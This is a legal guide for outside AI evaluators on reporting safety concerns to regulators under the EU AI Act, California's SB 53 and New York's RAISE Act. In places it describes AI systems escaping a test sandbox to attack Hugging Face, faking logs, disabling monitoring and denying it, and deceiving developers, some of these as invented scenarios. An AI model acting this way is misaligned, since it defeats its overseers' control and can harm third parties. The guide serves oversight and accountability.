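# Reporting AI safety concerns to regulators as an outside evaluator: the EU, California and New York

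## Outside evaluators and the three laws

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a developer's AI model without being employed by the developer. Outside evaluators look for dangerous capabilities (useful help with a biological weapon, for example), weak safeguards, and behaviour such as escaping human control. An evaluator may conclude that a model is unsafe, or that the company has handled it badly, while the company judges the risk acceptable and continues towards release. The evaluator then needs to know whether there is a public authority to tell and whether telling it would achieve anything.

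Three laws are relevant to an outside evaluator who wants to report an AI safety concern to regulators: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). All three deal mainly with the duties of developers. Outside evaluators appear in them mostly as people whom a developer consults, and seldom as people who might report the developer. Evaluators therefore have to work out which legal category they fall into, which depends a good deal on how they got access to the model.

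### Kinds of outside evaluator

An evaluator under contract usually sees more of a model than any other outsider. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their most advanced models, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access these evaluators get: the model's internal activations, its written chains of thought, and versions with the fewest safety measures. In return, they must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, so they also have the most to lose by talking about an unreleased model. Under both the California and New York laws, giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying"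 it, so the developer's public safety documents may not yet be due when the evaluator makes the finding.

The law treats an evaluation organisation and the staff member who ran the test as separate reporters, even when they agree about the result. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, offers its whistleblower channel to individuals with a professional connection to a developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies in this group. It does not list a contractor's own employees, though the wording is probably broad enough to include them. A tester's position is less secure in California, where SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical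 safety incidents. That describes a tester's work at an evaluation firm fairly well, but the developer does not employ the tester. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, reads the protection as covering employees of the companies that SB 53 regulates, and a tester would be unwise to rely on anything broader.

An independent researcher who uses only the public product has no contract with the developer beyond the terms of service, sees the released version with its safeguards on, and cannot easily claim a professional connection to the company. In California and New York, this researcher counts as a member of the public. A researcher who applies and is accepted for access under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025) is in a middle position, stronger than an ordinary subscriber's. The Code obliges signatories to give an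 adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures, and to publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. (An exemption again applies to models similar to, or safer than, one with an established record.) Signatories also promise, on certain conditions, not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing.

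Government testers work for a public body, such as a national AI safety institute, and usually test by agreement with the developer. Their findings can carry formal weight in the EU, where signatories must take account of relevant information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when they identify a model's risks, if the AI Office has endorsed the source for that purpose. In the United States, a federal testing agreement can instead limit SB 53, which does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The RAISE Act has no equivalent clause.

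One organisation can hold more than one of these positions, for example by testing a model under contract in March and the public version in June. Its position for a given report depends on how it obtained the finding. An evaluator who can reproduce a confidential result on the public product may have more freedom to report it.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act calls the developer the "provider". As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a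 summary of their training content. The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and places heavier duties on their developers. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that define this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Developers of models in this class must carry out tests, including adversarial ones, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

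The AI Office receives reports about these models and also enforces the rules on them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes its authority over general-purpose models as exclusive, so a complaint that a developer has neglected these duties goes to the office rather than to a national regulator. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, did not change the enforcement date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office has since begun to use its powers, sending developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

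A developer that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission treats every version that the same developer derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever its name, and accepts that a product released now may therefore qualify for the 2027 deadline. Determining whether it does may require technical details that the company has not published, so an outside evaluator may not be able to tell whether the duties apply yet.

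The voluntary Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must satisfy the same articles of the Act by other means and persuade the Commission that those means are adequate. Signing matters considerably to evaluators because only signatories have made the Code's commitments on outside testing, access and retaliation. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and requires a signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report that sets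 out the model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable. The AI Office supervises signatories through its powers under the Act, as the Code has no enforcer of its own.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk, so a model can be subject to the AI Act's heavier duties but fall outside California's law. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

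California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports from developers and the public. Only the attorney general can sue, and the civil penalties apply only to large developers. An evaluator may therefore have a valid complaint about a small company with a very capable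 model, but the act attaches no penalty to that company's duties.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law, but the state has since amended it to be more like California's. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so evaluators cannot use it before then. Its thresholds are the same as California's, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and Morrison Foerster describe the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical too. The act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York State, which will seldom exclude a major commercial model. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, again from both developers and the public. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.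 The attorney general can seek penalties from large developers, and the new office can impose smaller ones for registration failures. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI models from developers' duties, but their researchers can still report someone else's model.

### No licence before release

None of these laws requires a developer to get approval for a model before launching it. A signatory to the EU's Code may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but it sets the criteria and makes the determination itself. It must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though it can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the office to read the report and agree with it. California also allows a developer to publish its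 transparency report on the same day as it releases the model.

New York's requirement looks more like a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, and contains no assessment of any model. The developer renews it every two years or when those details change. The office has no power to refuse a model on safety grounds.

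A report from an evaluator therefore does not by itself stop a launch; at most, it prompts an authority to use powers it already has. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a veto. The state laws provide for financial penalties after a violation.

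However, some legal duties apply before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training is complete. SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it begins training a frontier model, and a large developer must follow its published framework when it decides on a release and when it uses a model extensively in-house. An evaluator with early access may therefore have evidence of a breach that has already happened, which makes a stronger report than a prediction of what the model will do after release.

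### Five questions to ask of any channel

Whether a reporting channel is of use to an outside evaluator depends on five things.

1. Who may use it? The AI Office has separate tools for people who work with developers, for the general public, and for "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. The incident forms in both states are for developers and any member of the public.

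2. For what subject? Anyone may use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but not for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. The state forms are for critical safety incidents, a narrow class that many alarming test results will not fit.

3. Must anyone read the report? In both states officials must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The difference is one word in the statute, and it leaves an evaluator's report to the discretion of the office that receives it.

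4. What can the authority then do? The body that receives a report is not always the one that can act on it. The AI Office does both jobs, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services would have to pass a matter to the attorney general before anyone could seek a penalty.

5. Is the reporter protected? This covers retaliation, breach of a confidentiality agreement, and exposure of the reporter's name. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* but requires names and contact details from people who use the complaint form. SB 53 has protections for covered employees, and the RAISE Act has none for whistleblowers of any sort.

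The answers for a single channel can differ between evaluators. A contractor's employee and a hobbyist may find the same flaw, but only the employee can plausibly claim access to the EU's anonymous inbox. Both can use California's public form if the flaw has led to something that counts as an incident, though the employee also has to consider the terms of anything they signed.

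## Deciding what kind of finding it is

An outside evaluator with an alarming result first has to work out its legal category, which determines how to report it. The public incident forms in California and New York are only for critical safety incidents. If the developer has instead broken its own published rules or misled people about its model, the state's attorney general handles the matter. In the EU, the developer must report a serious incident, while other evidence of danger is relevant to whether the developer has properly assessed and reduced its risks.

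Findings fall into four types:

- An incident is an event that has already happened and meets a legal definition: a "critical safety incident" in the two states, or a "serious incident" in the EU.
- A breach is a developer's failure to do something the law requires. In both states, this includes a large developer's failure to follow its own frontier AI framework.
- A false statement is a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or the developer's management of it. For large developers, the ban extends to claims about compliance with the framework. Neither state penalises a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time.
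- A danger is a capability or behaviour that could cause great harm, although nothing has happened that counts as an incident and the developer has neither breached a duty nor made a false statement.

The same facts can fit more than one type of finding. A company whose model attacks a stranger's server may also have ignored the containment rules in its framework and told the public that its test environment was secure. Looking for a breach or a false statement is worthwhile even when the event itself raised the concern, since neither depends on harm. The watchdog group Midas Project took this approach when it accused OpenAI of not publishing promised risk assessments (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Other laws may also apply. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other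 Equitable Relief*, over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law in its caption and alleges misleading statements about safeguards.

A danger on its own is the hardest finding to report. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the attorney general that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has complied with the act. Neither state law provides a form for members of the public to report such a danger.

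### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, is only one part of the California Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer's handling of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. Finally, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

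- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes some very large harms. A model that helps with a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each poses no catastrophic risk in this sense, although the losses total $2 billion. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage either.

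The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. An evaluator who tests whether a model helps with weapons should therefore compare its answers with what a search engine or textbook offers, and include the comparison in any report. Harm that a model causes together with other software counts if the model materially contributed to it, so a developer cannot dismiss a finding merely because the model acted through an agent's tools.

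The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

### Critical safety incidents

A critical safety incident can take four forms, and three of them require actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), or their alteration or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. In both cases, injury to one person is enough, but property damage alone is not.

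Harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk also counts. This most naturally means that the harm itself must reach the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the act this way, as covering incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The text states no minimum for the harm, so an evaluator could argue that a smaller harm qualifies if the risk behind it was catastrophic, but relying on that argument would be unwise. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody would probably fall outside all three forms.

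SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which includes theft of weights that leads to property damage and covers less powerful models. This definition helps determine which employees are protected but does not widen what the public can report to the Office of Emergency Services.

### Deception and the evaluation exclusion

The fourth form, deception by the model, is the most relevant to evaluators because it does not require any harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

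A model that lies to a user or an outside evaluator has not clearly deceived its developer. Even a successful lie to the developer does not always suggest a catastrophe. For example, a model that hides a shortcut in a coding task may have subverted monitoring without showing any greater risk of mass harm.

The exclusion for evaluations rules out many of the remaining findings. To find out whether a model will deceive, a tester usually creates a situation in which deception would help the model reach a goal, then watches what it does. Any deception the tester sees is not a critical safety incident, because the test was designed to elicit it.

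Read literally, the exclusion is fairly narrow. "This behavior" refers to deception, so the exclusion should not cover a test of hacking ability in which the model unexpectedly forges its activity logs. KQED has read it more broadly. After OpenAI's agents left a test of their hacking ability in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. California's emergency office also decided that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, one of its deputy directors told legislators on 10 August, according to Mission Local. He spoke before METR, an AI research non-profit, reported that the agents had faked parts of their logs, so his answer may not show how the office would treat well-documented deception, but it suggests that an evaluator should expect a cautious reading.

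The act gives no reason for the exclusion, but its likely purpose is to avoid penalising companies for testing. If every positive result in a deception test were reportable, developers that tested more thoroughly would have more to report, and so a reason to test less. The state would also receive many reports about behaviour that testers had deliberately provoked in controlled tests. In its findings, the Legislature describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, which fits this explanation.

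The objection is that dangerous behaviour often first appears in controlled tests. If developers must report deception only when it happens outside a test, the state learns of it late. The same findings say that incident reporting should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the purpose as tracking "severe or high-risk events", which need not be harmful. The exclusion also depends on the purpose of the test, which the developer's own staff are often best able to describe.

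The case for the exclusion is strong if the only alternative is to treat every test result as an emergency, but much weaker if serious test results and near misses could go through a separate, less urgent channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses near-miss reporting and voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 53 requires an annual review of who and what counts as a frontier developer or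 model, but not of the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to the exclusion would probably have to come from the Legislature.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
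- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than the states' in most respects. One death is enough, whether or not it involved stolen weights or a loss of control. Serious property damage qualifies well below $1 billion, and the definition covers infringements of fundamental rights, which California's and New York's do not. The words "directly or indirectly" can also cover cases where a person acts on a model's instructions. An accident during a test of a released model can be a serious incident if it causes one of the four harms, because the definition does not exclude evaluations. This is less certain before release, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model from the Act until the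 model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition has no provision on deception, and a test result that has harmed nobody does not qualify.

The boundaries are uncertain. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the definition does not cover general-purpose models.

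For these models, the European Commission's Code of Practice also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their model, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. The spy who copies a model without hurting anyone would therefore cause a reportable event in the EU but not in California. A signatory must report even when it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. However, the Code gives precedence to the Act's own definitions, so a company might argue that a breach with none of the four harms is not a serious incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, nevertheless lists such breaches among the events to report.

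The Code also recognises the "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. A near miss does not require its own incident report, but it can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report if it materially undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable. Other developments can also require an update, including evidence that the company's risk assessment is materially inaccurate. An outside evaluator's result could well be such evidence, even if it has caused no harm. Neither California nor New York has a comparable rule for a model's transparency report.

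A danger that hasn't caused an incident therefore matters more legally in the EU than in California or New York. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's recital 110, which lists reasonably foreseeable negative effects among systemic risks, along with actual ones. The developer must assess and reduce such a risk even when it has no incident to report.

### Four findings worked through

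The four findings below are invented. In each case, a large developer has signed the Code, and its model exceeds the computing thresholds in all three laws.

Suppose a contracted evaluator builds a test in which the model can finish its task only by switching off the developer's monitoring software. The model switches it off and then denies it. In California and New York this is not a critical safety incident, because the evaluator designed the test to elicit deception. In the EU it is not a serious incident, because it harmed nobody, and if the test was properly sealed it was probably not a near miss either. The finding therefore counts as a danger by default. It becomes evidence of a breach if the framework prescribes a response to such behaviour and the developer does nothing. It becomes evidence of a false statement if the developer announces that testing found no deception. In the EU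 the result is also relevant to loss of control, one of four systemic risks that the Code specifies for assessment, and it may require an update to the Model Report. The evaluator should record exactly what the test was for and whose monitoring the model evaded, since the same conduct in a routine coding test might be an incident.

In another test, an agent that is supposed to attack a dummy network gets onto the internet and breaks into a real company's database instead. Nobody is hurt, and the company spends $2 million on repairs. Because the loss of control caused no death or injury and the damage is far below $1 billion, only the deception provision could make this a critical safety incident. If the agent falsified its logs to mislead the developer, the evaluator can argue that a hacking test was not "designed to elicit" deception, but must also show a materially increased catastrophic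 risk. The emergency office's response to the Hugging Face attack makes success doubtful. In the EU, the developer would have to report the attack under the Code as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the damage might also amount to serious harm to property. If the developer had not yet released the model, it might argue that Article 2(8) puts the test outside the Act, although the Code's commitment to report incidents covers a model's entire lifecycle. Under any of the laws, the evaluator should check what the developer had promised about containment.

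In the third finding, an evaluator reports that a model gave expert-level help on six of ten weapons tasks. The developer writes in its system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that outside testers found no meaningful help. In both California and New York, the developer's claim may be a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the public incident form is the wrong place to report it. A system card can also serve as the legally required transparency report, which must summarise the results of risk assessments carried out under the framework. If the outside test was one of those assessments, misstating its result may breach that duty too.

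The developer is likely to argue that it made the statement in good faith. The best answer would be dated correspondence showing that it had received and understood the evaluator's report. But both state laws let developers redact material to protect trade secrets or security, for example, if they describe what they have removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models contain no general ban on misleading public statements, but signatories to the Code of Practice must include available reports from their outside evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. If the Model Report repeats the error, the AI Office may be able to compare it with the evaluator's report.

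Finally, a developer's framework promises real-time monitoring for misuse of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. The developer says that its new model is above that level, and an evaluator establishes that the company released it without the monitoring. This is a breach in both states from the day of release, even if nobody has been harmed. Proving it depends on the framework's wording, since a promise to "consider" monitoring is much harder to break than a promise to install it. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach, so New York's rule may produce commitments that are easier to test. The evaluator must also check which version of the framework was in force, since a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. OpenAI faced a similar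 accusation over its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026, and a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was confident in its compliance.

In the EU, the missing monitoring would be evidence that the developer had not adequately reduced a systemic risk. If the developer removed the monitoring after launch, the Code would have required it to complete a full reassessment and update its Model Report before putting the changed model on the market.

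| Finding | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in a test built to provoke it | Danger; the evaluation exclusion applies | Same, if the company develops or runs the model partly in New York | Danger; no serious incident, but may require an updated Model Report |
| Agent leaves its test and enters a real company's system | Probably not a critical safety incident unless the agent also deceived the developer; possible breach of the framework | Same, if the company develops or runs the model partly in New York | Serious cybersecurity breach that a signatory must report; possibly serious harm to property; the developer may dispute both if the model was unreleased |
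| System card misreports the evaluator's results | False statement, unless made reasonably and in good faith; possible breach of the transparency duty | Same | No general ban on false public statements; possible breach if the Model Report is also wrong |
| Release without the safeguards promised in the framework | Breach of the duty to follow the framework | Same, and the framework must be more detailed | Possible breach of the duty to reduce systemic risk |

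## Confidentiality agreements and protection from retaliation

An evaluator who knows what kind of finding they have may still not be free to report it. Most of what a contracted evaluator knows about an unreleased model is confidential, and the developer could sue for breach of contract if the evaluator passed it to a regulator without permission. The developer could also bring a trade-secret claim, which doesn't depend on a contract. Trade-secret law protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, which may include test results from an unreleased model.

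A company can respond more simply by ending the evaluator's access. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an evaluation firm that loses one as a client may struggle to replace it. A researcher who uses the public product risks much less, usually an account and the work that depends on it.

### What access agreements restrict

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) provides the clearest public evidence of what evaluators sign, including illustrative excerpts from the company's contracts. Confidential information includes models that OpenAI has not released to the general public, the outputs of those models, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract. The evaluator agrees not to disclose any of this and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual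 accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the result of an assessment.

One excerpt allows disclosures "required by law or court order" if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets the company take part in the proceeding. A response to a subpoena would count as "required by law", but a report to a regulator normally would not, because neither the AI Act nor the two state laws require an outside evaluator to report anything. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntary reports to public authorities, so an evaluator who wants to make one without the developer's consent needs a law that overrides the contract.

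The restrictions loosen after release. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on results from the generally available version. A tester who found a flaw before launch might therefore repeat the test on the public product and publish only the second result. The same excerpt exempts information that the evaluator develops independently, but only if the people who develop it have had no access to the confidential material, so it is safer for a colleague from outside the project to repeat the test where possible. Another excerpt, for suppliers, still requires OpenAI's approval for any publication.

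Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model or which developer it belongs to, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the chance of a leak but leaves a worried tester with few colleagues to consult. Before testing starts, an evaluation organisation should decide who may hear such a concern and make sure its contracts allow testers to tell that person.

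Review by the developer does not necessarily hide the main findings. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the organisation had redacted from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to the company. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted.

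Evaluators should try to negotiate the right to publish a statement like this. If a developer insisted on removing something important, the evaluator could refuse to make the statement, and readers would notice its absence. An express exception for confidential reports to regulators would be even more valuable. The companies cooperated in both of METR's cases, so those cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer objected to the conclusion itself.

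### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The EU protects outside evaluators much better than California or New York does. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in *Article 87* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the EU's general whistleblower law to reports of infringements of the act. That law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. When the AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, the Commission warned that people who broke non-disclosure agreements to report AI Act breaches had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive has covered these reports since 2 August 2026. It works through each member state's implementing law, so the details vary by country.

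#### Which evaluators the directive covers

Article 4 of the directive protects employees and others who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed people, volunteers, and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". A tester employed by an evaluation firm closely fits that last description. The breach can be in another organisation that the tester deals with through work. Protection can begin before the working relationship starts and continues after it ends, so it also covers someone who learns of a breach while negotiating a testing contract.

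Independent researchers have a weaker claim to protection. The recitals of the EU directive, which explain its purpose, justify protection by the reporter's economic dependence on the organisation concerned, and state that "ordinary complainants or citizen bystanders" do not need it. This probably excludes someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary subscription. A researcher whose project depends on free access under the Code of Practice has a better argument, because the directive does not require the work to be paid and the recitals support covering people connected "in a broad sense" to the organisation. If the developer has signed the Code, the Code's commitment against retaliation may also help.

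#### Reasonable grounds

To be protected, a reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of the report, that the information is true and concerns an infringement of the AI Act or another EU law that the directive covers. A reporter who makes an honest mistake is still protected, and their motives are irrelevant. The protection extends to reasonable suspicions, including about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. It does not extend to unsubstantiated rumours, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

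A competent evaluator should be able to show reasonable grounds for believing a test result, but it can be harder to show that the result concerns a breach. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The capability is dangerous, but developing a model that has it is not in itself a breach, and the Article 2(8) exclusion may apply to the testing. The tester has a stronger case with evidence that the developer is about to release the model without adequate safeguards, which would probably breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. The tester's report should name the duty and explain why the tester thinks the developer has breached it or soon will.

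#### Confidentiality and liability

Under Article 21, a person who reports in accordance with the directive has not breached any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach. The protection extends to lawsuits for defamation, copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets. Under Article 24, no agreement can waive or limit these rights, so a developer cannot prevent a protected report by adding a stricter confidentiality clause to the contract.

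The necessity test limits what the evaluator may hand over. The recitals exclude "superfluous information" that the reporter had no reasonable grounds to think necessary. A tester who reports missing safeguards could attach the transcripts that demonstrate the problem, but would risk liability by adding unrelated details about how the developer trained the model. The directive protects someone who copied documents in breach of a contract, but someone who obtained them by hacking can still face criminal liability. The directive also leaves the rules on classified information unchanged, which may limit what government testers can report.

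Going to the press or publishing the finding online is riskier than going to a regulator. The directive lets a person report to an authority without telling the developer first, and it protects reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office on the same conditions as reports to national authorities. Public disclosure has extra conditions. It is protected if an earlier report to an authority led to no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. It is also protected if the reporter reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an official report would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. An evaluator who publishes first would have to persuade a court that one of these exceptions applied.

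#### Retaliation and evaluation firms

Prohibited retaliation includes dismissal, blacklisting, loss of business, and early termination of a contract for goods or services. Once an evaluator shows that they made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove that it was justified. It is harder to challenge a developer for letting a testing contract expire than for cancelling it, because the directive expressly lists non-renewal only for temporary employment contracts. The evaluator could still argue that non-renewal counts as loss of business.

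Only a natural person can be a "reporting person", so an evaluation firm cannot itself be a whistleblower. But Article 4(4) extends the protective measures, where relevant, to legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. The recitals list blacklisting, business boycotts and refusal to provide services as examples of indirect retaliation against such an entity.

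An organisation that wants this protection should therefore have an individual make the report, ideally the person who did the test. A letter signed only in the organisation's name may not count as coming from a reporting person. Even if a named individual makes the report, the developer might argue that the organisation planned the disclosure and broke the contract itself. The organisation could respond by citing Article 21(7), which shields everyone referred to in Article 4 from liability for reports under the directive, but the words "where relevant" leave room for dispute.

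The directive also protects testers from retaliation by their own employer. If an evaluation firm dismissed an employee for reporting a client to the AI Office, the employee could challenge the dismissal even if the client had played no part in it.

#### Evaluators outside the EU

People outside the EU can use the AI Office's channel, but the directive may not protect them at home. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which had some input into the channel's policies, wrote in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the protections apply to individuals whose contracts are governed by EU law. A California-based employee could report but would get no EU protection against retaliation.

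Under the recitals, protection should not depend on EU citizenship, so an American working for an evaluation firm in Paris can qualify. Someone employed in San Francisco under a California contract probably can't, even if they are a French citizen. This is a serious gap because many evaluators work in the United States or the United Kingdom. The AI Office's main safeguard for them is anonymity, which is weak when only three or four people have seen a test result.

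### California's "covered employee"

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. The definition of "covered employee" describes only the employee's responsibilities and does not specify whether the employee must work for the developer, so it is unclear whether a tester at an evaluation firm is protected.

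The argument for including the tester starts with the act's wording. The California Legislature could have written "an employee of a frontier developer", but did not, and a tester is an employee whose job is to assess the risk of critical safety incidents. Including testers also fits the ban on restrictive contracts, because a developer's confidentiality agreement with an evaluation firm can prevent the firm's staff from going to the attorney general. The act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so legislators knew that outsiders did this work. Finally, the act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

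Other provisions suggest that the developer must be the employer:

- Section 1107.1(a) protects reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee" or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This describes colleagues and managers in a single company.
- Section 1107.1(d) requires the developer to notify all covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in its workplaces and informing new and remote staff, or by writing to every covered employee each year and obtaining an acknowledgement. A developer cannot easily do this for another firm's changing staff.
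- Section 1107.1(e) requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates on the investigation.
- Section 1107.1(h)(5) says that a temporary injunction does not prevent a developer from "disciplining or terminating a covered employee" for unrelated conduct. A developer can end an evaluation firm's contract, but it has no power to discipline or dismiss the firm's employees.

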